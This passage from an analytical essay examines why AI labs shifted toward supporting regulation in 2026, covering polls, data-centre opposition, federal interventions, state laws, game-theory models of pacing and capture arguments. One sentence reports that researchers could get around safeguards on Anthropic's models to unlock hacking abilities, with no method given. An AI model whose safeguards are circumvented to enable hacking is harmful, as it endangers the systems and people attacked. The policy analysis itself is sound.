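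During those four months, Annenberg found no significant change in how people expected AI to affect the country or in the share who thought government regulated it too little (68%). This suggests that the backlash neither came from growing fear of AI nor caused it. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and about a fifth mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills. Far fewer mentioned general worries about AI. When Quinnipiac asked opponents to choose from a list of reasons, 72% picked electricity costs.

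Higher bills also reduce support among people who would welcome a local data centre. In a poll that FiftyPlusOne describes, nearly a third of them changed their minds if it would cost households $5 a month. At $50 a month, only a third still supported it.

Local opposition to data centres quickly affected construction and politics. Residents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to a Data Center Watch count cited by Lichtenberg. Over the summer, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, moved to pause or restrict construction, which both had earlier welcomed. On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every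 Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) found one win for the industry, in Harwood, North Dakota.

### Jobs, children and warnings of catastrophe

Fear for jobs also grew, and unlike the data-centre backlash, it is about AI itself. Pew found that 71% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among under-30s, the share rose from 61% to 73%, which may help explain why their general view of AI became more negative when other people's didn't. In October, 84% of registered voters called AI a threat to American workers, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). 商傳媒 reported that fewer said the same of foreign competition (74%) or illegal immigration (60%).

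Most of this concern is about job losses that people expect in the future. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people worried that it would make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. In Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), 53% worried that AI could put someone in their household out of work.

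It's harder to say whether harm to children moved opinion. Of 13 areas Annenberg asked about, only privacy had a worse balance of expected good and harm than children's safety online, but a single poll can't show a change. The closest trend available is in Quinnipiac's polls on education, where the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose from 54% to 64%. Concerns about education cover cheating and lost skills as well as children's safety.

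Warnings of catastrophe drew wide attention in September, when Jacob Coxon's resignation post passed 100 million views. In a poll soon afterwards, 69% of adults said they had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slowdown, while 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Yet the share who thought AI was harming society was 39%, compared with 36% in August, a difference small enough to be chance. The warnings may have raised fear of extinction in particular, but no pollster seems to have asked the same question about it before and after.

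Lichtenberg suggests that the data-centre backlash had prepared an audience for Coxon. He also cites Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades," in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience doesn't show how serious the risk is. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly wanted the president and Congress to prioritise AI, although it still ranked below inflation and the economy.

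### Elections

Lab leaders have to care about the politicians voters elect, even if they ignore the voters themselves. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (May 2025) predicted that the public would turn on AI and that politicians would respond with regulation. The first prediction has held up well. The second has come true in some states and towns, but Congress has so far only introduced bills.

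One obstacle is that voters have no obvious way to vote for AI regulation. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. President Trump opposed a slowdown, and 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, according to the Associated Press's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). But people who disapprove of a president's AI policy may base their vote on other issues.

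Some tech leaders privately feared a "lasting political crisis" stretching into 2028, according to a Politico report quoted by Lichtenberg. It's less clear that this fear changed any lab's position. The strongest evidence that it did is Amodei's shift on state laws after the election, but the criticism of Anthropic's draft bill could explain that shift equally well. The voluntary accord at the White House came five weeks before the election, and 商傳媒 notes that it didn't specify any consequences for breaking it. This is roughly what one would expect if the companies and the administration wanted to reassure voters without committing to much, but it hardly proves that they did.

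The companies' proposals also don't match the public's complaints. Amodei's plan for mandatory testing wouldn't lower electricity bills or save jobs. If public anger had dictated the design of these proposals, they would presumably have dealt more with those complaints.

Public concern could still have mattered by widening the Overton window, the range of positions a politician can safely hold at a given time, so that executives could make demands they already wanted to make. Amodei has said that his sense of what was politically possible limited what he asked for in earlier years. On this account, public concern made a request he already found reasonable more likely to succeed, without changing his view of it.

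### Building permits

A town that refuses a data centre permit imposes a cost directly, without waiting for Congress. Labs need new data centres to train larger models, and $130 billion of delayed projects is a large sum even for this industry. The evidence of officials changing course is also clearest here, since Abbott and Shapiro both did.

But the refusal concerns a building, and a developer can respond by paying for power lines, using less water or moving to another county, without forming an opinion about frontier models. No lab appears to have said that a refused permit led it to support AI safety rules.

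The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) suggests that the two issues could become connected. In its June poll of likely voters, opposition to a local data centre fell from 57% to 38% if the project came with AI safety rules. If the issues do become connected, labs would have a commercial reason to accept regulation. However, the institute campaigns for such rules, and its poll mentioned them to people who might never have raised them. Data centre opponents who gave Gallup reasons in their own words mostly talked about water, energy and the neighbourhood. A promise of lower bills might have reduced opposition just as much.

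### Recruits and customers

Labs hire many young people, and young people have turned against AI faster than any other age group. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year. A company that needs scarce engineers might adopt safer policies to attract them, and Amodei says that Anthropic's practices bring in recruits. However, people who apply to AI labs are not typical of their generation, and nobody has published figures on how many candidates refused offers because of a lab's stance on regulation. The comments on *Pacing the Frontier* also give little sign that staff signed it because the public was upset.

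Customers have put even less pressure on the labs. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, although changes in the question make the exact rise uncertain. People who dislike where AI is going still use it to look things up. Anthropic has generally asked for stricter rules than OpenAI, even though it has far fewer consumers who could pressure it. In the same survey, only 6% of adults used Anthropic's Claude, while 44% used OpenAI's ChatGPT.

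### Steering the rules

Amba Kak, a former AI adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, co-directs the AI Now Institute, which advocates AI regulation. In remarks published by the institute, she argues that widespread public fear and scepticism have changed tech companies' tactics. She says executives can no longer sustain opposition to every rule, so all of them are making their next best move, which is "to place yourself in the driver's seat."

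A desire to steer regulation explains several things that a change of heart alone doesn't. A company with that aim would publish its own design before Congress had one, support regulation in general and fight over the details. Anthropic's October draft, with its weak power to block models, looks a lot like that. The mismatch with public complaints also fits, because testing for rare catastrophes could satisfy a general demand for "regulation" at less cost than protecting jobs would. Even Leading the Future, the committee that spends heavily against strict rules, accepts some guardrails.

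The timing is a problem for Kak's argument. If public opinion had made opposition untenable, it should have done so in 2025, when almost as many Americans wanted regulation and the companies still opposed it. Her argument works better if the companies were responding to AI's growing priority among voters and the damage at local ballots, rather than to the majority itself. "Every single one" is also too strong, because Zuckerberg publicly rejected pacing, and Amodei asked for mandatory tests in 2023, before there was much of a backlash to manage. Wanting to steer regulation doesn't imply insincerity either, since an executive who really fears AI has every reason to want well-designed rules and will probably favor his own design.

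Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Navigator Research found that the group people trusted most to regulate AI was independent experts outside government and the industry. Proposals for outside testing partly meet this preference, depending on who chooses and pays the testers.

### Plan A's political awakening

*AI 2040*, also called Plan A, is the most detailed scenario of how public concern might lead to strict limits. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project and co-written by Daniel Kokotajlo, is presented as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours.

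In the scenario, AI becomes the central issue of the 2028 presidential election because people are anxious about economic disruption and about AI that designs its own successors. Both candidates "try out increasingly dramatic ideas on the campaign trail." In 2029, the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway acceleration, and they hold AI at the level of top human experts during the 2030s. This delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each government regulates its own companies under the deal, so public concern affects the labs through government action and doesn't depend on persuading them.

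Something like the scenario's first stage arrived in 2026, two years early and for somewhat different reasons. Economic worry was central, as in the scenario, but people were reacting mainly to expected job losses and to electricity bills. Lange noted in September that AI's effect on the labour market was still unclear. The dramatic ideas also came early. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and Steve Bannon, a Trump ally from the opposite end of politics, also called for federal action.

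Voters in 2026 could stop a data centre in their own county, but the next stage, a verified treaty with China, looks much further off. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would connect AI with China, since most treat them as separate subjects. The same reader thought a candidate could outdo every rival by promising to nationalise the AI companies. The polls give the scenario some support. In Lange's report, 73% of adults thought developing AI safely mattered more than staying ahead of other countries, and 23% disagreed. A candidate could probably win votes by promising to slow AI development, but would first have to persuade people to let the issue decide their vote.

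## How do government action and the threat of it change the companies' positions?

A company can start supporting a rule it still dislikes if the rule is going to pass anyway, because it may gain more by helping to write the rule than by fighting it and losing. Political scientists have studied this behaviour mostly in environmental policy, where companies have spent decades opposing rules and then complying with them.

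Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, explains a company's strategy by whether a rule would help or hurt its business and how strong the company thinks the pressure for regulation is. He applied the idea to the European Union's carbon market.

| | Rule looks unlikely | Rule looks likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule would hurt the company | Oppose it | Hedge |
| Rule would help the company | Stay out of the debate | Support it |

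A company that hedges accepts that some rule is coming and works to make it milder. Its interests are the same as when it opposed the rule, and it has changed only its estimate of how likely a rule is to pass.

Drahos (2025), in *Breaking ranks*, develops this account using American oil and gas companies' positions on methane rules. He separates genuine support, where a company wants the rule, from strategic support, where it would prefer no rule but expects one. Companies that back a likely rule get better access to the officials writing it. They may also back a national rule to escape several local ones. But a company that speaks up for regulation risks getting a harsher rule than it wanted and annoying its peers. One oil executive told Drahos that "you don't want to let one issue compromise" your influence on others.

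If AI companies behave like this, their requests for regulation should rise and fall with the chances of a law passing, regardless of changes in the models. A company that mainly fears the technology should keep asking for regulation even when officials aren't interested.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. It also asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for better science, and a spokesman warned that the industries involved employed more than 200,000 Americans.

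DuPont argued against restricting CFCs in aerosols, but consumer companies began dropping CFC sprays in 1975, and federal agencies then moved to phase out most of the rest. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the limits to other uses, and DuPont helped organise a trade association to resist. Then the pressure eased, because new estimates of ozone loss were much lower and the Reagan administration disliked new regulation. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes, which customers wouldn't pay extra for while they could still buy CFCs.

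In 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. By mid-1986, EPA officials were calling for an immediate 85% cut in CFC production. DuPont's scientists concluded that growing production would cause significant ozone loss. One of them, Joe Steed, believed that strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. That September, DuPont issued a position statement that supported an international limit on CFC emissions but insisted that current levels posed no immediate hazard.

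The limit also suited DuPont commercially. The two main CFCs had made little money since the late 1970s, because the loss of the American aerosol market had left producers with too many factories. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the skill to make them. But customers would switch only if governments restricted the cheaper chemicals. DuPont hinted at this in its statement, complaining that neither the market nor regulation had provided "the needed incentives." According to *Du Pont*, a critical history by Greenpeace, Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN's environment programme, later said that producers supported the treaty because their CFC patents had expired. DuPont officials denied that patents had influenced them.

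The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required countries to halve CFC production by the end of the century. DuPont preferred it to a domestic law that might have demanded faster cuts. In early March 1988, its chairman still saw no need for dramatic reductions. Three weeks later, after an international panel found that the ozone layer was already thinning over populated areas, the company announced that it would phase out CFCs completely (Los Angeles Times, *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*). A DuPont witness told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe counter that the company had already turned towards substitutes in 1986, and that its officials knew the panel's findings would bring faster regulation.

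By 1986 the evidence, the threat of regulation and the prospect of profit all favoured a limit on CFCs, so we can't tell which of them moved DuPont. The early 1980s are slightly more informative, because the company stopped preparing for a world without CFCs when the threat receded. But the scientific estimates had also become less alarming, so we can't separate the effect of the threat from that of the science.

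DuPont also had another product to sell once governments had restricted the first. A lab that agrees to slow down has no such replacement, so the threat of regulation should produce more hedging and less genuine support in AI than it did in chemicals. DuPont couldn't control the measures that followed. Congress taxed its windfall profits and limited some of the substitutes, and President George H. W. Bush brought the American deadline forward to 1995. An AI executive considering whether to back a mild bill could reasonably worry that stricter measures would follow.

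### State laws the companies couldn't stop

The retreat of 2025 is good evidence for Meckling's account. Altman turned against the licensing he had once proposed after the new administration had made federal rules unlikely, and shortly before the House of Representatives voted for a ban on enforcing state rules.

The ban failed on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill. States remained free to regulate AI, and three of them have since enacted laws on frontier models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties.

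| Law | In force | Main duties of large developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

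New York's law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. None of the three laws requires a company to get approval before releasing a model, but they have become stricter over time. California relies largely on companies' own reports about themselves, whereas Illinois will have outsiders check them.

OpenAI's position on SB 53 looks like hedging. It had opposed SB 1047 outright, but a month after the Senate vote it asked only for easier ways to comply with SB 53. Meta praised SB 53 only after it passed. However, SB 53 was much milder than SB 1047, so a company that judged each bill only on its content might have taken the same positions.

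Anthropic fits the theory less well. Amodei opposed the ban on state laws after the House passed it, and the company endorsed SB 53 before it became law. The company was asking for very little, but it could easily have stayed silent at the time.

The spread of state laws also helps to explain why companies want pre-emption, since Drahos finds that firms like a single rule. OpenAI and Google asked for it in March 2025, before any of these laws existed but after SB 1047 had shown how far a state might go. The administration tried to help them in December 2025, when President Trump issued an executive order on pre-empting state AI laws. Lathrop GPM, a law firm, treats that order as a forerunner of his order on frontier models the following June. But a president can't override a state law by order alone, and Illinois enacted SB 315 seven months after the December order.

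### Why Washington became interested

In the spring of 2026, concern about AI-enabled hacking changed the administration's attitude, and Anthropic was partly responsible. The company had briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before announcing it, according to RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*. On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of the largest American banks about Mythos. In a summary, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) also stresses that models can find unknown flaws and write working attacks with little human help.

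Officials already had agencies, budgets and laws for cyberattacks. They had nothing similar for an AI system that escapes human control, which probably made that danger easier to put off. Anthropic also helped create the pressure it later faced. In Meckling's theory, companies respond to the pressure around them, but a lab that knows its unreleased models' capabilities can raise the alarm itself.

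On 4 May, news reports revealed that the White House was considering pre-clearance for new models. The next day, the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, similar to those Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach that had put rapid innovation first. The three new signatories can't have negotiated their agreements overnight, but they may have known what officials were discussing.

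On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models," based on a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order sets no tests for biological weapons or automated AI research, two of the four dangers in Amodei's June proposal.

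An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days for its review, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Those officials expected some form of review and were bargaining over its length, which is close to a textbook case of hedging. The White House was also uneasy about what it was doing. The law firm King & Spalding quotes a White House post denying that this was oversight of AI models, because "that level of government overreach" would chill speech and innovation.

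### The interventions of June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department went much further and required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including foreigners on its own staff. An American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's models and reach their full hacking abilities. Anthropic had no quick way to block only foreigners, so it switched off both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Fable 5 returned to customers after the government lifted its controls on 30 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

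The executive order had promised that its section on frontier models didn't authorise mandatory licensing. Commerce relied on export-control law instead. Mayer Brown considers this unprecedented, since the department's published opinions had held that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal question unsettled.

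The government asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6 but did not order it to. Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer," and about 20 partners would get the model first, according to Quartz (2026). A source told Axios that officials had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI said the model hadn't reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules, according to Fortune (2026). The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the model, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July.

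These events gave the companies a practical reason to want a law. Before June they could expect to be left alone without one, but afterwards they risked a sudden letter from the Commerce Department under a statute that might not apply. Even a company that dislikes regulation could prefer published thresholds and a right of appeal to that. Altman told staff that he wanted "a more sustainable approach" for later releases.

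The interventions came too late to have given Amodei and Altman their main ideas. Amodei had asked for mandatory testing in 2023, and Axios links to an April 2026 preview of Altman's international plan. On 4 June, eight days before the Commerce letter, Anthropic called for a way to pause development. Hassabis published his design in mid-July, after both interventions, and it begins with the kind of voluntary review the administration preferred. Government pressure explains why three detailed designs appeared within five weeks better than it explains what Amodei and Altman put in theirs.

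The government restricted only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and those two companies made the most detailed requests in November. Meta, xAI and Nvidia changed their positions less. This is consistent with the restrictions having changed minds, but officials chose those models because they were so capable, and people who build very capable models have other reasons to worry. Hassabis is a partial exception, since he proposed a regulator even though the government hadn't restricted any of Google's models.

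On 4 August the White House brought the leading companies together to review the voluntary testing process that Trump had ordered in June. The companies agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026), but Forlini (2026) reports that the administration had no plans to publish the details. Outsiders therefore can't tell which models the process covers or how much the companies conceded.

### A "morally binding" accord

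On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Google's Sundar Pichai. Each company promised to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of its board review the findings. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to oversee it.

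Earlier that day, he had promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies were already taking some of the steps in some form. The text says it may make sense to turn them into law "over time" but sets no date.

The accord committed Anthropic to much less than Amodei had proposed in his essay seventeen days earlier. He told reporters at the White House that the way to address AI's risks was "still under discussion," and two months later he was asking Congress for binding rules. His signature is therefore weak evidence of what he wanted. Zuckerberg's and Huang's agreement is slightly stronger evidence of their views, because they had been among the least willing to accept regulation and now agreed to outside audits. But they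 were invited by a president who opposed restrictions, and nobody could enforce the terms.

A voluntary agreement can also weaken the case for a law, because politicians can point to it as proof that they have acted. The companies may have had that in mind, but if so, some of them soon gave up the plan.

### When government punishes caution

The Trump administration has often pushed companies away from rules, although most theories of business and regulation assume that governments push companies towards them. Its dispute with Anthropic over military work began when the company asked for assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. The American Bazaar reports that the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers unsafe to rely on.

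Courts have disagreed about the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Amodei signed the White House accord four days after the ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported.

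The dispute is about how the military may use AI, not about a safety law. But any lab with government contracts can see that it may lose business if it sets conditions on its technology. Drahos lists relations with political leaders among the pressures that shape a company's position, and here that pressure discourages companies from openly criticising the administration's approach. Having worked for Anthropic may also count against someone in government. Collin Burns, a former employee, became director of the Commerce Department's testing centre in the spring and was reportedly pushed out after four days.

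The dispute doesn't seem to have made Anthropic quieter. The company kept funding a campaign for AI safeguards, and Amodei asked for more regulation in each of his essays that year. The dispute may even have made it keener on laws that restrain officials as well as developers, as its October draft bill would have done. The effect on other labs is harder to see, because a company that stays silent to protect a contract leaves no record of what it would have said.

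The administration isn't united, either. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, publicly dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture," VandeHei and Allen report. But by July, according to Axios, officials had privately admitted that a completely hands-off approach could not be sustained.

### The bills open in December

The three federal proposals would replace these improvised interventions with a legal process. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act relies on approval before release, as Hashim and colleagues explain.

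The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which would give pacing a legal basis. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long time in this industry.

Amodei did not necessarily move first, although he published his five principles a few days before all three proposals were available. House members had introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, and Democrats had won both houses of Congress on 3 November. He asked for more just after a law had become more likely, as a hedging company would, but he had already said in June that the government should have the power to block models. OpenAI's support for the Senate talks is harder to attribute to the election, since it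 came seven weeks earlier, in mid-September. But the company had spent the summer negotiating with officials over GPT-5.6, and it may have decided by then that some form of approval was unavoidable.

None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. Any bill this Congress doesn't pass will lapse when the new one meets in January, and Trump can veto whatever the new Congress sends him. If a veto starts to look certain, the companies will have little to fear from Washington, much as in 2025, when most of them asked for less. Those that had only been hedging would have little reason to keep asking for a law.

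## Do competing companies want regulation to stop a race or to protect their lead?

A lab can want a law even when Congress isn't threatening to pass one. If it would like to slow down but expects its rivals to overtake it, a law that slows everyone could solve that problem. A law that smaller rivals can't afford to follow would also help the lab, but it would harm the public. Either motive could lead a lab to publish the same essay or give the same testimony to Congress.

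### Two labs

Suppose two labs must each choose between pacing and racing, and each gets a score for how good the outcome is for it, counting money, safety and anything else it cares about. If both pace, each gets 3. If only one races, the racer gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2.

| Lab A's score, Lab B's score | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
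| Lab A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Lab B paces, Lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. Lab A therefore does better by racing whatever Lab B does, and the same is true of Lab B. So both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to pace don't solve it, because each lab gains by breaking its promise.

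A penalty above 1 solves this, because racing is always worth exactly one point more than pacing here. With a penalty of 1.5, a lab facing a pacing rival gets 2.5 by racing and 3 by pacing, and a lab facing a racing rival gets 0.5 by racing and 1 by pacing. Both labs then pace and get 3 each, and neither is penalized, so a lab in this position has a good reason to ask for a law that would punish its own racing. If inspectors catch only half of the labs that race, the penalty has to be above 2.

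Now suppose both labs fear an uncontrolled race so much that pacing together is the best outcome for each of them.

| Lab A's score, Lab B's score | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab A paces | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Lab A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Lab A does better by pacing if Lab B paces (4 against 3) and by racing if Lab B races (2 against 1). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or an assurance game. Neither lab gains by switching alone, whether both are pacing or both are racing. If Lab A thinks Lab B will pace with probability *q*, pacing gives Lab A 1 + 3*q* on average and racing gives it 2 + *q*, so it should pace whenever *q* is above one half. Inspectors who could show each lab what the other was doing would give the labs enough trust to pace without a penalty.

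### Which game are the labs in?

Anthropic has described the stag hunt almost exactly. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company's June research on AI that builds its own successors, in which Anthropic expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would keep racing even then. Amodei's plan also starts with embedded evaluators, which he calls the key step for verifying any commitment to pace.

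Other statements fit both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. The staff letter says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow," but slowing alone is the worst outcome in both tables. Axios called the labs' position a classic prisoner's dilemma because a lab that slows alone risks defeat, which is just as true of a stag hunt. The failure of the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause also fits both games. No lab paused, and Felstead says this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

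Amodei's remark in November that only a law could ensure universal compliance sounds more like the prisoner's dilemma, but it is consistent with Anthropic's offer in June if the labs have different preferences. Suppose Lab A's scores come from the second table and Lab B's from the first. Lab B races whatever happens, so Lab A races too, because 2 is better than 1. Lab A would sincerely pause if Lab B did, but it needs a law to change what Lab B does. This mixed case is probably the most realistic, since Zuckerberg has rejected pacing outright. In a report published the day before Anthropic's research, OpenAI also said that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

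Neither table predicts what happened later in 2026, when OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks. In both tables a lab either paces or doesn't, whereas a leading lab can lose a few weeks and stay near the front. Caution may also bring some rewards. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If such rewards raised the score for pacing alone from 1 to above 2, a lab in the stag hunt would pace whatever its rivals did. Amodei is asking for a law, so he evidently doesn't think the rewards are that large.

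### The case for regulatory capture

The prisoner's dilemma also describes a cartel. Two companies that agree to produce less can both earn more, but each is tempted to cheat, so both would welcome a government that punished cheating. The 3 points for pacing together could stand for a safer world, or for lower computing bills and less pressure to cut prices. Evidence that the labs are stuck in a race therefore doesn't show that they want to end it for the public's benefit.

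In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it serves them. He thought that what they wanted from the state included barriers to new competitors and limits on substitutes for their products. In AI, the new competitors are start-ups, and the substitutes are models that anyone can download and run.

David Sacks argues that Amodei's November plan would favour big labs over start-ups. He calls its costs "fixed costs that big labs can absorb," especially when a lab sells a single family of models, VandeHei and Allen report. He says the plan wouldn't work at all for the many small custom models that businesses are now building. In August he had warned that a federal agency would leave models waiting in long queues for approval, and called it "a DMV for AI," after the offices that issue American driving licences (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's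 Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). A lab with popular products already on sale can survive a long wait more easily than a start-up with one product and a year's cash.

Critics who favor open-source AI were making their case by late 2023. Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's AI lab, warned that big companies' lobbyists might win rules that hurt smaller ones, Stars and Stripes reported. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, said governments shouldn't "preemptively anoint winners" with rules that only the largest firms could satisfy. Open models let other companies build AI tools without paying Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, so a rule that discourages open models removes a cheap alternative. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's plan to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics. The same testing rule can also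 be harder on an open model than on a closed one, because nobody can recall an open model after its release.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic called for a slowdown while it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slowed every company equally would help keep the leader ahead.

This argument doesn't require anyone to be lying. The critics have interests too. Martin Casado, one of the most outspoken in 2023, is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups and has helped fund Leading the Future.

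### What a revenue threshold changes

To illustrate the fixed-cost argument, suppose that complying with a law costs a company $10 million a year in staff, audits and paperwork, regardless of its size.

| Annual revenue | Share of revenue, no threshold | Share of revenue, $500 million threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $20 million | 50% | 0% |

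Without a threshold, the burden on the smallest company is 2,500 times as heavy as on the largest, and the law would probably put the smallest company out of business. New York's threshold removes that burden entirely. Sacks's argument is therefore strong against a rule that covers every company but much weaker against existing state laws.

Amodei replied in a post on X in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies while helping smaller competitors. He said the company had objected to SB 1047 because the bill set its threshold too low.

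A threshold only partly answers the objection. A company that has just passed $500 million carries a burden about 83 times as heavy as the largest company's, though it could probably manage, since the burden is less than two cents in each dollar. A fixed threshold can also cover more companies over time. Sacks conceded in October that some ideas in Anthropic's draft bill could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but said it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The bill treated any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations as a frontier model, and ordinary companies will reach that number as training gets cheaper. This is a good reason to raise the threshold regularly or add a test of company size, as Anthropic's June framework did, rather than have no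 law.

Kahn also doubts that regulation makes industries concentrated. He repeats a quip by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, and points out that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He admits that big chains find compliance easier. The comparison is a little unfair because a sandwich shop doesn't need billions of dollars of chips, but that difference supports his argument, since the price of computing excludes far more companies from the frontier than a $10 million audit would.

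### Telling the motives apart

A company that wants regulation to stop a race should accept rules that fall hardest on the leading companies, exempt small firms, and let outsiders block its releases. A company that wants to protect its lead should resist all three and prefer rules that burden its rivals more than itself. The three labs whose leaders published designs for regulation have mixed records on these points.

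| | Rules that would cost it most | Exemptions for small firms or models | Outside power to block its own release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Asked for a 60–90 day wait before a new model helps build the next | Supported them in SB 53 and in its own framework | Asked for it in June and November; made it hard to use in its October draft |
| OpenAI | Proposed limits on capability, without a number | Asked for them in 2023 | Asked for it in 2023, rejected it in 2025, and moved back towards it in 2026 |
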